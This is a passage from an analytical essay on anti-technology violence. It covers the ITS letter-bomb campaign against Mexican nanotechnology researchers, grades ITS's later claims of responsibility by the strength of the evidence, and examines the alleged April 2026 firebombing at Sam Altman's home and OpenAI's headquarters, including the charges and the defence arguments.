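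No such match is public for the other five devices. The April and May bombs probably came from the same source, since the August statement claimed them too and the May note referred back to April. The case is weaker for the autumn devices, because newspapers had by then described the campaign in detail and anyone could have copied it.

The bombers were still at large in late August 2011, according to Physics Today's *Unabomber copycat bomb injures Mexican scientists* (2011), and Phillips mentioned no arrests a year later. Without a trial, no court has tested any of this evidence or established who wrote the statements.

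### What ITS said about nanotechnology

ITS predicted "nanocontamination", meaning pollution by tiny manufactured particles, and a "nano-bacteriological war" in which a laboratory error or an explosion of pollution would release modified viruses into air, food and water. It said people who had defended nanotechnology would then realise their mistake. According to Gerardo Herrera Corral, ITS also expected self-aware artificial intelligence to dominate the world and accused scientists of helping "the system" to control people.

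The most lurid prediction was grey goo, a speculative disaster in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the environment. The idea comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines small enough to build things from individual molecules. A machine that could build anything could also build a copy of itself, and the copy could do the same.

The danger is that the number of machines doubles with each round of copying. If a machine takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to copy itself, one machine becomes two after 1,000 seconds, four after 2,000 seconds, and 2<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* rounds. Ten hours is enough time for 36 rounds, which would produce more than 68 billion machines. Each would be far too small to see, but within a couple of days they would together weigh more than the Earth if their supplies never ran out.

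In practice, the machines would run out of energy or of the right atoms in whatever they were consuming. Grey goo therefore requires a machine that can live off almost anything in nature, copy itself without help, and withstand every attempt to stop it. Nobody had built one when ITS was writing. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* pointed out that nanomachines did not yet exist, and that a broad consensus was forming only on the need to study how nanoparticles affect health and the environment.

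According to Fox News's summary of its statement, ITS confused these two subjects and feared that nanoparticles themselves would reproduce. But the nanoparticles of 2011 were ingredients in products such as skin cream. They may be toxic, which is a good reason to test them, but they cannot copy themselves.

### Whether catastrophe was the reason

Gizmodo's *Terrorists attack nanotechnology labs with bombs* presented ITS as trying to stop grey goo. If that were right, the Mexican bombs would be an early case of violence by people who feared a technology would destroy the world, and a close precedent for what is alleged in the Altman case.

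This reading has some support. Grey goo would destroy forests and animals along with people, so even someone who cared only about wild nature would have reason to fear it. ITS also chose to target nanotechnology rather than, for example, oil companies. It gave several pages of reasons for thinking the field dangerous and named the people who had persuaded it.

But the rest of what ITS said and did suggests that it used catastrophe mostly to illustrate a broader case against technology and civilisation. In its August statement, ITS concluded that technology and civilisation as a whole would be to blame for any environmental disaster. Someone who feared only grey goo would have no reason to oppose civilisation, and would be satisfied by a ban on self-replicating machines or by proof that they were impossible. ITS asked for neither, and dismissed even the medical benefits of technology as a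 trap.

ITS gave another explanation for its interest in nanotechnology. In its first statement, it called the field the furthest advance in the history of "anthropocentric progress", meaning progress that puts human beings at the centre of everything. Phillips similarly concludes that anarcho-primitivists dislike many kinds of research, including cloning, geoengineering and neuroscience, but see nanotechnology as the clearest symbol of science out of control. On this view, ITS would have objected to nanotechnology because it was advanced, whether or not it was dangerous.

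ITS talked about making scientists pay, and its choice of victims also fits a wish to punish better than a plan to prevent a disaster. Armando Herrera Corral did not build self-replicating machines. Injuring him could do very little to stop other countries from developing them, and bombing Greenpeace could do nothing.

Lubrano describes eco-extremists similarly. He writes that they fight to defend nature and take revenge on the "hypercivilised", people who have become cogs in the technological system, rather than to build a better future. They expect industrial civilisation to destroy itself in any case. ITS adopted the name eco-extremism only later, so it may not have held all of this outlook in 2011, but its August statement already contained the main idea, that civilisation was guilty.

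Even so, the predictions of disaster probably helped to direct a general hatred of civilisation towards a small group of scientists, and may have made attacks on them feel urgent. If nobody had ever thought of grey goo, ITS would probably still have existed, but it might have picked different victims.

### How far the "Unabomber-inspired" label fits

Popular Science called ITS "Unabomber-inspired", and Physics Today called the August bomb the work of a copycat. The comparison to Kaczynski came from ITS's own statement, which praised him, and from journalists who noticed the resemblance. Castillo, the prosecutor, identified ITS from the burnt note and said its motive was opposition to nanotechnology. He did not mention Kaczynski in the remarks that the Associated Press quoted.

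Like Kaczynski, ITS disguised bombs as ordinary post, sent them to academics, and used the threat of further violence to get publicity. Gerardo Herrera Corral writes that the note at the scene threatened more explosions if the newspapers ignored it. But ITS published its reasons from the start and named the people it might attack next, while Kaczynski planted bombs for 17 years before he sent his essay to the newspapers.

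Jack Levin, an American criminologist quoted in Physics Today, was not surprised by the imitation, because he thought killers inspire other killers. He thought such people write manifestos mainly to look like heroes, and that personal pathology drives them as much as politics does. This is a reasonable general warning against taking manifestos at face value, but Levin had no special knowledge of who the bombers were.

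In UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021), Sean Fleming calls ITS the most prominent of the groups that Kaczynski inspired and says that it "picked up where Kaczynski left off". Unlike Kaczynski, however, ITS blamed civilisation. Fleming explains elsewhere that Kaczynski opposed the industrial system but did not share green anarchists' broader hostility to "civilisation".

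Early in 2012 Kaczynski wrote a scathing letter about ITS, criticising its ideas about revolutionary action as naive and its analysis of past social movements as careless. He still wanted a revolution and was objecting to the group's strategy, so the letter gives no reason to think that he had turned against violence. It does show that he was not directing the group. "Unabomber-inspired" is accurate in the sense that ITS admired Kaczynski and borrowed his methods and some of his ideas, but the term is misleading if it suggests that ITS was carrying out his programme.

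ITS also drew on peaceful writers. Gizmodo reports that it cited Drexler and Bill Joy as major reasons for its beliefs about nanotechnology. Joy had quoted Kaczynski, whom ITS admired, in *Wired* eleven years earlier. ITS adopted Joy's fears but ignored the peaceful remedy he proposed.

### The dispute over the ETC Group

Some Mexican scientists partly blamed the attacks on peaceful critics of nanotechnology, specifically the Action Group on Erosion, Technology and Concentration (ETC Group), a small Canadian non-profit that was among the first to raise concerns about the field. ETC wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Silvia Ribeiro, its Latin America director, argued that there were too few studies of the toxicity of manufactured nanoparticles, and that no government had rules explicitly covering nanoscale risks.

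Researchers could debate that case on the evidence, and many agreed that parts of their work raised real safety questions. But ETC's more speculative material infuriated them. ETC had taken up the idea of grey goo, and an introductory guide it published warned that merging living and non-living matter would probably produce hybrid organisms that are "not easy to control".

Miguel Méndez Rojas, who coordinated the nanotechnology department at the University of the Americas Puebla, told Phillips that ETC "promotes beliefs, but they are not based on facts". Beatriz Xoconostle Cázares, a biotechnologist at Cinvestav, often debated with ETC in public. In September 2011 she arrived at work to find that someone had set fire to her laboratory, where she was developing crops that could resist drought and insects. A month later arsonists attacked a neighbouring researcher's laboratory. Xoconostle Cázares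 did not hold ETC responsible for the fires, but she feared that it was spreading alarm about technology and that extremists might use its views to justify their actions.

Ribeiro denied that ETC's reports lacked a factual basis. She said that ETC had "nothing to do with ITS" and had strongly condemned its violence, which she called a "sick development". She thought the bombs were helping nanotechnology, because they reduced a complicated debate to "Do you want nanotech or the bomb?" She complained that both violent people and uncritical defenders of the field were obstructing open discussion of the facts.

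Ribeiro was answering an accusation of complicity, which Xoconostle had not made. Xoconostle was worried about ETC's influence. Condemning an attack does not address that worry, because a group can sincerely condemn an attack by someone who has read its reports. But Phillips gives no evidence that anyone in ITS had read ETC's reports. The hybrid organisms in ETC's guide resemble the modified viruses ITS described, but ITS named Joy and Drexler as its sources, and both had written about such dangers before ETC's campaign could have reached ITS.

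ETC's critics would also need to explain why its warnings had this effect in Mexico and almost nowhere else, since ETC shaped the debate in many countries. Protesters in France shut down public meetings on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, but they did not send bombs to the speakers. Barbara Harthorn, who directed a research centre on nanotechnology and society at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that most of the 125 environmental groups she was following around the world kept to questions of health and safety. Harthorn and her colleagues also combined 22 surveys from the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan, and found that on average more than 51% of respondents said they knew "nothing at all" about nanotechnology.

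Méndez Rojas attributed the attacks mainly to Mexico's poverty, poor education, ignorance of science, and climate of violence. The country's drug wars had killed around 55,000 people since 2006. Mexico had also made nanotechnology a strategic priority in 2002 and invested heavily in it, so there were many more laboratories and courses that could be attacked. Richard Widick, a sociologist at the same Californian university as Harthorn, pointed to the global economic crisis and a growing belief that ecological catastrophe was close.

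These conditions help explain when and where the attacks happened, but not why only a handful of the millions of people affected sent bombs. ETC's warnings don't explain that either.

### Gerardo Herrera Corral's answer

Two weeks after the bomb at Monterrey Tec, Gerardo Herrera Corral asked scientists and the police, in an essay in *Nature*, to take ITS seriously, however absurd its rhetoric. He wanted laboratories, companies and professional associations to be more careful about the parcels they accepted. He named ITS and his brother because, he wrote, terror "should not succeed in establishing fear and imposing conduct".

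He said that opposing technology was "not an unacceptable way to think", and that people might well debate whether further development was desirable. But he thought ITS had missed the crucial point that the problem lies in how people use technology. Alfred Nobel's dynamite was useful in mines and quarries, but people could also post it in a parcel to someone they wanted to kill.

This would not have persuaded ITS, which denied that technology is a set of neutral tools. Nor would it entirely reassure someone worried about grey goo, who fears an accident. Herrera Corral gave Phillips a better answer to that worry a year later. He led Mexico's experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The public had worried that a new collider there would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN set up a committee to study the real dangers, physicists published articles on the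 question, and senior scientists replied to thousands of emails. Herrera Corral thought nanotechnologists should do the same.

Such work is more likely to reach the large undecided public than people who have already decided to build bombs. But it at least treats a prediction of disaster as a claim that may be true or false, and it gives worried people a place to raise their concerns.

### What changed at the universities

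Within two days, Monterrey Tec announced metal detectors at the entrances, vehicle inspections, dogs to search for suspicious objects, identity checks, and escorts for visitors. The federal attorney general's office told universities and companies involved in nanotechnology to improve their security and report anything unusual.

The University of the Americas Puebla, home to Mexico's first nanotechnology laboratory, went further and set up a task force of professors, guards and administrators. Méndez Rojas had suggested it after hearing a warning that ITS would attack campuses outside the capital. The university began to check cars and turn away anyone without an appointment. By 2012, a visitor had to go through a 15-minute identity check and walk to the meeting with two guards. Méndez Rojas said that some people no longer came to see him, but that he felt safer.

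The anonymous security guide of 2011 told institutions to remove from their websites the names and locations of academics in eight fields, including nanotechnology, robotics and computer science. The advice made sense because ITS had singled out scientists by name, but universities need students and colleagues to be able to find researchers. The guide also described a typical member of a group such as ITS as young, nervous, scruffy and dressed in black. That description was less sensible, because it would have cast suspicion on many students and would not have helped stop a bomb sent by courier.

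Hugo Aboites, an education specialist at the Autonomous Metropolitan University, warned that strict precautions could create "institutionalised fear". Universities exist to train people and share knowledge, he said, and should not reproduce police control of the population. Campuses in seven states and the capital had tightened their security by August 2012, but the national association of universities thought that only a third of the country's campuses had done enough.

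A few real bombs had made it easy for anyone to close a university for a day. At least ten campuses received bomb threats, though nobody knew whether these came from ITS or imitators. On 31 May 2012, a hoax forced evacuations at a university in Xalapa. The same day, soldiers and emergency workers rushed to an engineering faculty in Boca del Río over a suspicious device that turned out to be a professor's forgotten briefcase.

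The fear did not spread far outside Mexico. Rice University in Texas warned its nanotechnology staff and students to be wary of packages, but Wade Adams, who directed its nanotechnology institute, told the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that "we're not too concerned at this moment". Another American researcher in the field said that driving to work was more dangerous. They were probably right, since every bomb up to then had gone to a university in or near Mexico City.

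ITS did not drive people out of nanotechnology. Méndez Rojas said that the number of students in nanotechnology programmes across Mexico rose from 500 in 2011 to 800 in 2012. That growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that the campaign frightened many students away, though enrolment might have risen even faster without the bombs. Nor does it show that the bombs helped the field, as Ribeiro thought they would, because the government had been promoting nanotechnology for a decade. Méndez Rojas added that established researchers would not switch fields, because they would lose decades of work and millions in investment.

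The attacks changed the lives of some of those most directly affected. A year after the bomb, Armando Herrera Corral had left the technology park and become head of postgraduate studies. Neither he nor Aceves would discuss the bombing with *Nature*. Xoconostle was still working on her crops at Cinvestav, but she told Phillips, "I'm terrified of these people."

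## Attacks that were claimed but not proven

After the 2011 letter bombs, ITS kept claiming attacks for most of a decade, first in Mexico and then in South America and Europe. Courts and police have confirmed a few of these. For many others, including several killings, investigators found explanations unrelated to ITS.

A claim of responsibility is good evidence only if a group is much more likely to claim an attack it carried out than one it did not. ITS made its claims hard to judge. By 2013 it was saying it might take responsibility for an attack months later or not at all, according to Business Insider India's *Mexican Anarchists Are Blowing Up Scientists And The Government Is Freaked* (2013). A group with that policy can claim an old crime without explaining the delay, and its silence about a new one does not show whether it was involved.

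### The killing of Ernesto Méndez Salinas

Ernesto Méndez Salinas worked at the Institute of Biotechnology of the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), in Cuernavaca. At about eight in the evening on 8 November 2011, someone accosted him as he was driving and shot him several times. Justice in Mexico's *UNAM Professors Killed* (2011), written eight days later, said that many people suspected a robbery. It did not mention ITS. About a thousand students and staff marched to demand that the authorities investigate his death and that of Yadira Dávila Martínez, a researcher at the same institute who was killed that August.

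Mexican newspapers reported the arrest of one suspect in January 2012 and another in February. The authorities attributed the murder to a criminal gang with no connection to ITS.

ITS's claim seems to have reached the press about a year after those arrests. In an article on 8 March 2013, 16 months after the shooting, Business Insider India described the claim as recent. The article reported no detail from the claim that only the killers could have known. It said that before the claim, people had attributed the death first to Mexico's general violence and later to a series of carjackings.

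The official account is also open to doubt. An arrest does not prove guilt, and Agustín López Munguía, a colleague of both victims, complained at the time that drug money had penetrated the justice system. But even if the police arrested the wrong men, the group's claim is weak evidence that it committed the murder, because the claim came late and the group wanted to frighten scientists.

Méndez Salinas was also not a nanotechnologist. UNAM lists eight research projects under his name. Seven are about astroviruses, which cause gastroenteritis, and the eighth is about how certain viruses leave the cells they infect. He wrote his doctoral thesis on rotaviruses and won two Mexican prizes for work on gastrointestinal disease. His staff record, UNAM's *Ernesto Mendez Salinas*, lists his fields as biochemistry, molecular biology, biotechnology and applied microbiology.

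Even so, Lubrano wrote in May 2026 that ITS killed a "nanotechnology scientist" in Mexico in 2011, and offered this as a prominent example of attacks on representatives of technology. He didn't name the scientist, but almost certainly meant Méndez Salinas. The mistake about Méndez Salinas's field may come from the 2013 statement, in which ITS threatened nanotechnology and biotechnology researchers together.

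Lubrano has other cases of attacks on individuals, so his broader argument does not depend on this example. Leaving it out changes the history of violence against researchers more. If ITS killed Méndez Salinas, he was the only researcher killed in either Kaczynski's campaign or ITS's campaign of 2011, but the evidence that it did is very poor.

### Two deaths at UNAM in 2016 and 2017

In August 2014 ITS announced that it had merged with about a dozen other groups under the name Reacción Salvaje (Wild Reaction). The alliance lasted a year. By February 2016 ITS was using its own name again, and it called itself "eco-extremist" on a new blog, *Maldición Eco-extremista* (Eco-extremist Curse).

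That June someone killed José Jaime Barrera Moreno, head of chemical services at UNAM's chemistry faculty. ITS claimed the killing in a statement on the blog, which VICE News quoted: "We stabbed the head of chemical services". Investigators concluded that Barrera had died in an argument with a co-worker, and by mid-July the Mexican press was attributing the murder to three employees. ITS had named the right weapon, but this supports its claim only if the weapon was not already public knowledge.

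In the same statement, ITS repeated its claim to have killed Méndez Salinas and also claimed to have killed a computing student in March 2016, according to Plumas Atómicas' *Grupo eco terrorista se adjudica el asesinato de trabajador de la UNAM*. Repeating a weak claim can make it look established. A reader who first learned of the Méndez Salinas case in 2016 would have found it in a list of murders, with no indication that the police had made arrests four years earlier.

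Lesvy Berlín Osorio, a student, died on UNAM's main campus in Mexico City in May 2017. ITS claimed in an interview with Radio Fórmula that its members had killed her. But a security camera had recorded an argument in which her boyfriend hit her, and the autopsy found that she had been strangled with a telephone cable. The authorities ruled out terrorism and treated her death as a case of violence against a woman. A false claim like this can do harm even if nobody in the group has attacked anyone, because it gives the public someone else to blame while the police are still investigating.

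ITS also claimed responsibility for the fatal stabbing of a priest, Rubén Díaz Alcántara, in October 2017, but the authorities said the killing arose from a personal matter. It claimed responsibility for a fire at a timber yard in Mexico City in June 2018, which the authorities blamed on an electrical fault, and for a bus fire in Chile, which officials attributed to a technical failure.

ITS could claim attacks with little effort, because Mexico had many unsolved murders, a claim required only an email or a blog post, and several news organisations published what ITS told them without checking it. Journalists sometimes reported more than ITS had claimed. After an explosion at the tower of Pemex, the state oil company, in January 2013, the government blamed gas. Business Insider India reported that ITS had claimed responsibility, but in the passage it quoted, ITS only accused the government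 and media of lying about the evidence.

### Better evidence from Jalisco and Chile

On 8 February 2016, packages containing explosives were found at two government offices in the state of Jalisco, one belonging to the agriculture ministry and the other to Conacyt, the national science council, which funds much of the country's research. A bomb squad dealt with both packages, according to Plumas Atómicas, and nobody was hurt. Days later, the Jalisco attorney general's office attributed them to ITS. The targets fit what ITS had said about science, but no trial has tested the attribution.

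The strongest evidence comes from Chile, where a parcel bomb injured Óscar Landerretche, chairman of the state copper company Codelco, on 13 January 2017. ITS claimed the attack. Landerretche did not believe that Chile had an eco-terrorist group, and suspected that "greater interests" had staged the bombing to look like the work of one.

On 4 January 2019, a bomb at a bus stop in Santiago injured five people. That May, police defused a device intended for Louis de Grange, the president of the Santiago Metro. ITS claimed both attacks and published pictures that it said showed the parcel for de Grange.

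Police arrested a suspect, Camilo Gajardo Escalona, in August 2019. A verdict published by Chile's judiciary, the Poder Judicial, finds that Gajardo left the device meant for de Grange. It classes the attack on Landerretche as sending an explosive parcel and attempted aggravated murder. *El lobo solitario*, a University of Chile account of the case, says that investigators established his responsibility for the bus-stop bomb and three other attacks, and that he had marked the parcels with the initials ITS and HMB.

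This refutes Landerretche's suspicion that powerful interests staged the attack, but it does not show that an organisation called ITS sent the bombs. Prosecutors described Gajardo as a lone wolf. The day after his arrest, ITS denied that he was a member or had carried out any of its attacks, but the Chilean press reported that he had ITS material and had been in contact with the group on the dark web.

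If the court was right about Gajardo, ITS's denial was wrong. The people who wrote its statements may have been protecting him or themselves, or they may not have known who was carrying out attacks in their name. The pictures, if genuine, support the first explanation, because whoever published them had probably got them from Gajardo or someone close to him. Either way, ITS in Chile looks more like a name an individual could adopt than a chapter of a Mexican organisation.

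### Claims in other countries

The evidence that ITS expanded elsewhere comes mostly from its own statements. In April 2016 a cell said it had left explosives at the Argentine Nanotechnology Foundation and emailed threats to several researchers, but the authorities treated these as isolated incidents and did not mention ITS. In December 2017 a parcel exploded at a postal depot outside Buenos Aires and injured two workers. ITS said it had addressed the parcel to a specialist in science, whom it did not identify. Police never found the sender.

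In Brazil, ITS claimed responsibility for attacks on street furniture and police vehicles in Porto Alegre. Police there searched houses and found anarchist publications and material for explosives, but denied a connection with ITS. ITS also said it had burned two of the federal environment agency's trucks in April 2019. The government attributed the fire to protests by employees.

The evidence is better in Scotland. Police carried out a controlled explosion of a device near Edinburgh Castle in January 2018, and ITS claimed it in blog posts and emails. Officers arrested two Greek nationals in Edinburgh in June 2021, and one man later pleaded guilty in a Scottish court. As in Chile, the case proves what one person did but not how large an organisation, if any, supported him.

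### A scale of evidence

These cases differ so much that it helps to rank the evidence for each one. From weakest to strongest, the grades are:

1. Claim only. A group says that it carried out the attack, but gives no detail that an outsider could not have learnt from the news.
2. Claim with inside knowledge. The statement contains unpublished details that match what investigators found.
3. Police attribution. Police or prosecutors publicly name the group as responsible.
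4. Charge. Prosecutors accuse a particular person and will have to produce evidence in court.
5. Conviction. A court finds that person guilty, or the person pleads guilty.

The order is only a rough guide. If police name a group only because it claimed the attack, their attribution adds no evidence, and a statement containing accurate details that weren't public would be stronger evidence. The two highest grades concern individuals, so judging whether ITS was responsible also requires knowing how the convicted person was connected with it. The table marks a claim as "contradicted" if investigators found another explanation, which makes it less credible than a claim nobody has managed to check.

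| Attack that ITS claimed | What investigators or courts found | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb at Monterrey Tec, August 2011 | Unpublished details matched; state prosecutors named ITS | Inside knowledge and police attribution |
| Other letter bombs, Mexico, 2011 | No public match of details | Claim only; stronger for April and May |
| Shooting of Ernesto Méndez Salinas, November 2011 | Unrelated criminal gang | Contradicted |
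| Parcel bomb in a Mexico City postbox, February 2013; postal worker hurt | ITS's role not confirmed | Claim only |
| Packages at two government offices, Jalisco, February 2016 | State attorney general's office named ITS | Police attribution |
| Killing of José Jaime Barrera Moreno, June 2016 | Argument with a co-worker | Contradicted |
| Parcel bomb to Óscar Landerretche, January 2017 | Gajardo guilty; ITS disowned him | Conviction |
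| Death of Lesvy Berlín Osorio, May 2017 | Terrorism ruled out | Contradicted |
| Killing of Rubén Díaz Alcántara, October 2017 | Personal matter | Contradicted |
| Parcel at a postal depot, Argentina, December 2017 | No culprit found | Claim only |
| Device near Edinburgh Castle, January 2018 | Guilty plea | Conviction |
| Timber yard fire, Mexico City, June 2018 | Electrical fault | Contradicted |
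| Device for Louis de Grange, May 2019 | Gajardo guilty; ITS disowned him | Conviction |

The claimed killings have the least support. Investigators found another explanation for all four in the table, whereas the best-supported attacks are bombs that killed nobody. ITS probably had some members or admirers who could send a parcel bomb, and it claimed murders reported in the news to seem deadlier than it was.

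### What the figure of 48 attacks counts

Lubrano is careful to write that ITS claimed responsibility for 48 attacks before its activity declined, but a reader could easily take 48 as the number of attacks it carried out.

The contradicted cases show that a list of claimed attacks can include accidents, as well as murders that other people committed. Applying the proportion of false claims in the table above to the total would not correct it, because journalists and police investigated murders more closely than, for example, a burnt bus. Claims of small acts of arson might be true more often, or they might just have been checked less closely.

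A list of claims can also leave out real attacks, perhaps including the unclaimed explosion at a courier company in October 2011. The true number could therefore be higher than 48, but it is more likely lower, because some claims are known to be false. Even an accurate total would not measure violence against researchers, since ITS's targets included buses, churches, shops and passers-by.

### Why databases cannot yet supply a better number

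Terrorism databases usually sort attacks by the attackers' ideology, which splits anti-technology violence across categories. An anarchist and an eco-fascist may burn phone masts for the same reason, but one attack is classed as left-wing and the other as right-wing. Lubrano says researchers have missed other attacks altogether.

Official statistics have the same limitation. Lubrano cites figures from Europol, the EU's police agency, that classify 46% of completed, foiled and failed terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023 as left-wing and anarchist, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. The percentages don't show how many of the attackers objected to technology, or whether that number rose or fell.

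Lubrano proposes that researchers recode the attacks in existing databases by motive. This would be worth doing, but it would not settle who carried them out. Someone who relied on ITS's statement to recode the Méndez Salinas murder would wrongly classify it as an anti-technology attack. A useful database would need to record the evidence of who carried out each attack separately from the motive, and to revise both when police make an arrest or a court reaches a verdict. Researchers could then count only convictions, or include cases with weaker evidence and see how much the total grows.

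## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters

The evidence about the attack on Sam Altman's home is much better than the evidence about the ITS attacks, where investigators had to match anonymous statements to bombs. Police arrested a suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, less than two hours after the attack on Altman's home, and he was carrying a document under his own name about "our impending extinction". This is the clearest case so far of alleged violence by someone who feared that AI would wipe out humanity, but Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty in state court, and no jury has heard the evidence.

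### The morning of 10 April

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the attack. Villalobos, an FBI agent who investigates domestic terrorism, swore it to persuade a judge that there was probable cause for an arrest, so it contains only the facts needed for that purpose.

According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to San Francisco and went to two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. At about 3:37 a.m. he allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail, which set fire to the top of a driveway gate. He then ran away. Cameras at the property recorded the attack, and nobody was hurt.

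At about 5 a.m. he allegedly arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, picked up a chair and struck the glass doors with it. Security staff told investigators that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. The complaint paraphrases the remark, so his exact words are not public. San Francisco police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and the document.

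The complaint does not name Altman or OpenAI, but both confirmed that they were the targets, according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). Hours after the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it would dissuade the next person from throwing a firebomb at their house.

The case that one man attacked both Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters rests on camera footage from the two places and on the document. His lawyers have argued in public mainly about his state of mind and the seriousness of the charges, and much less about who threw the firebomb.

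### The document

The first of the document's three parts is titled "Your Last Warning" and carries Moreno-Gama's name. According to Villalobos, it states that he "killed/attempted to kill" Altman, which suggests that he wrote it before he knew how the attack would end. It also lists what appear to be the names and addresses of AI companies' board members and chief executives, and of investors. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". The U.S. Department of Justice says he also asked others to join his movement.

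The second part is about extinction. The complaint gives its title and says it discusses the "purported risk" AI poses to humanity, but does not describe the reasoning. The third part is a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine" to redeem himself. On the day of the attack, Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college in Texas.

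If he wrote all this, he had at least two aims, to kill Altman and to get other people to attack more executives. The second is close to traditional propaganda of the deed. Kaczynski also wanted an audience, but he hid for 17 years and used a false identity, whereas whoever wrote this document signed it and carried it to the scene. A former college is an unlikely place to start a movement, so the writer does not seem to have planned the publicity very carefully.

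The published extracts don't explain how killing Altman was supposed to prevent extinction. The writer may have thought it would slow OpenAI down or frighten other companies, or he may only have wanted to punish a man he considered guilty. The invitation for Altman to "redeem" himself suggests that moral blame was part of the motive.

The extracts also don't show whether he would have accepted safe AI. The title of the second part suggests that extinction was his main fear. But Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, said his writings described hatred for the technology and for Altman. A person may hate AI, fear extinction, or both. The full text might show which mattered more to him.

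### What he had said online

Moreno-Gama had spent time in online communities that discuss AI risk. About two years before the attack, he joined the public Discord chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development. PauseAI says he posted 34 messages there. It says none explicitly called for violence, but moderators gave him a warning for one they thought was ambiguous.

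PauseAI also says he held no role, took part in no campaigns, attended no events and received no support. It banned him after news of the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, which the group describes as its normal practice after a ban, but stopped once PauseAI realised investigators might need them.

PauseAI has an interest in making the connection look slight, but its statement includes details that could embarrass it, such as the warning and the deletions, and investigators can check the number of messages. Discord later banned him too, for "off-platform behavior", meaning conduct outside Discord. The ban is consistent with PauseAI's account of the messages but does not confirm it.

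Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that PauseAI confirmed he was still posting in the weeks before the attack. Earlier in 2026 he also appeared on the forum of Stop AI, a separate group that wants to end the development of advanced AI. Stop AI says that he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" and stopped posting when someone told him it would.

He may have asked the question because he was already considering an attack, or because he wanted to argue about the ethics of violence and was checking the rules. Either way, he was thinking about violence at some point in the months before April, and he learnt that the group would not let him discuss it.

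In an exchange with the hosts of *The Last Invention*, a podcast about AI, Moreno-Gama raised the idea of "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione. Duffy writes that he "discussed" this, while Lubrano describes him as having called for it. On either account, he was thinking of the killing of a health insurance executive, which had nothing to do with AI, so at least one of his examples of violence came from outside the debate about extinction.

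His online history shows a long-standing interest in AI risk, so he probably did not adopt the subject at the last minute as a pretext. It does not show where he first encountered arguments about AI risk or when he decided that violence was justified.

### The charges

Federal and state prosecutors have brought separate cases over that morning's events. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists eleven state counts, eight relating to the house and three to the headquarters.

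| Case | Charges | Penalty if convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives | 5 to 20 years |
| Federal | Possession of an unregistered firearm | Up to 10 years |
| State, over the house | Attempted murder (two counts); igniting a destructive device with intent to murder; possessing one with intent to injure; possessing one in a public place; possessing an incendiary device; attempted arson; arson of a gate | 19 years to life, for the state charges as a whole |
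| State, over the headquarters | Attempted arson of an occupied building; attempted criminal threats; possession of a flammable substance | Included above |

Jenkins said the second count of attempted murder concerned a security guard at the house, according to *If I am going to advocate for others to kill* (Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026).

The statute that Villalobos cites for the federal firearm charge defines "firearm" to include any destructive device, such as an incendiary bomb. The charge therefore does not depend on the gun that state prosecutors say Moreno-Gama brought from Texas, and the complaint doesn't mention that gun.

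Neither federal charge requires prosecutors to prove why he acted. They could win by showing that he maliciously tried to burn property used in interstate commerce and that he possessed an unregistered incendiary device. The state charge of attempted murder requires an intent to kill, but a jury can find that intent without deciding whether it came from fear of extinction, hatred of Altman or something else. Convictions in both the federal and state cases might therefore leave his motive in dispute.

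### The prosecution's case

Matt Cobo, who then led the FBI's San Francisco office, called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". State prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama travelled with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets, acquired several containers of kerosene, and chose an hour when Altman would be asleep.

At a bail hearing in May, the prosecutor Heather Trevisan said that the suspect had planned the attack for weeks. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* quotes her as saying that he had to rent a car, get a gun and drive to California before he could find Altman and OpenAI. If she is right, he probably did not act on impulse after reading *The New Yorker*'s critical investigation of Altman, which came out only days before the attack.

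Trevisan went further, saying that he wanted to kill the people in the house or "flush them out and kill them when they left". The public evidence for this part of her account is weaker. The federal complaint says that he fled after throwing the firebomb, and it doesn't list a gun among the things police found on him at OpenAI. Two days later a housekeeper found a firearm in a hotel room registered to him. If that was the gun he had brought from Texas, he probably left it there during the attack, which would be strange for someone who meant to shoot people as they escaped. Prosecutors may have evidence that explains this, and the document would support a charge of attempted murder even if he planned no such ambush.

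Whether the attack was domestic terrorism is also unsettled. Craig Missakian, the US attorney, said that label would depend on evidence that Moreno-Gama meant to influence policy or officials, but some press reports left out that condition. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that authorities "will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism", and Bloomberg wrote that prosecutors were already doing so.

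The condition may be hard to meet. The people on the alleged list were executives, board members and investors, and the published extracts contain no demands of a government. A prosecutor could argue that killing the heads of AI companies would be a way to force a policy change. That argument would be stronger if that aim appears in the unpublished part of the document.

### The defence's case

Diamond Ward, Moreno-Gama's deputy public defender, told reporters on 14 April that he had been in "an acute mental health crisis". She said he had a history of autism and mental illness, and had been working at a pizzeria and attending community college. His parents said he had recently been in a mental illness crisis, they had been trying to get him effective treatment, and he had never been arrested.

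At the bail hearing, Ward told the judge that Moreno-Gama had sought treatment for problems that included psychosis. She said he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack, and had received more than one diagnosis. Trevisan complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report it gave to prosecutors. Ward replied that prosecutors were not entitled to anything more until 30 days before the trial.

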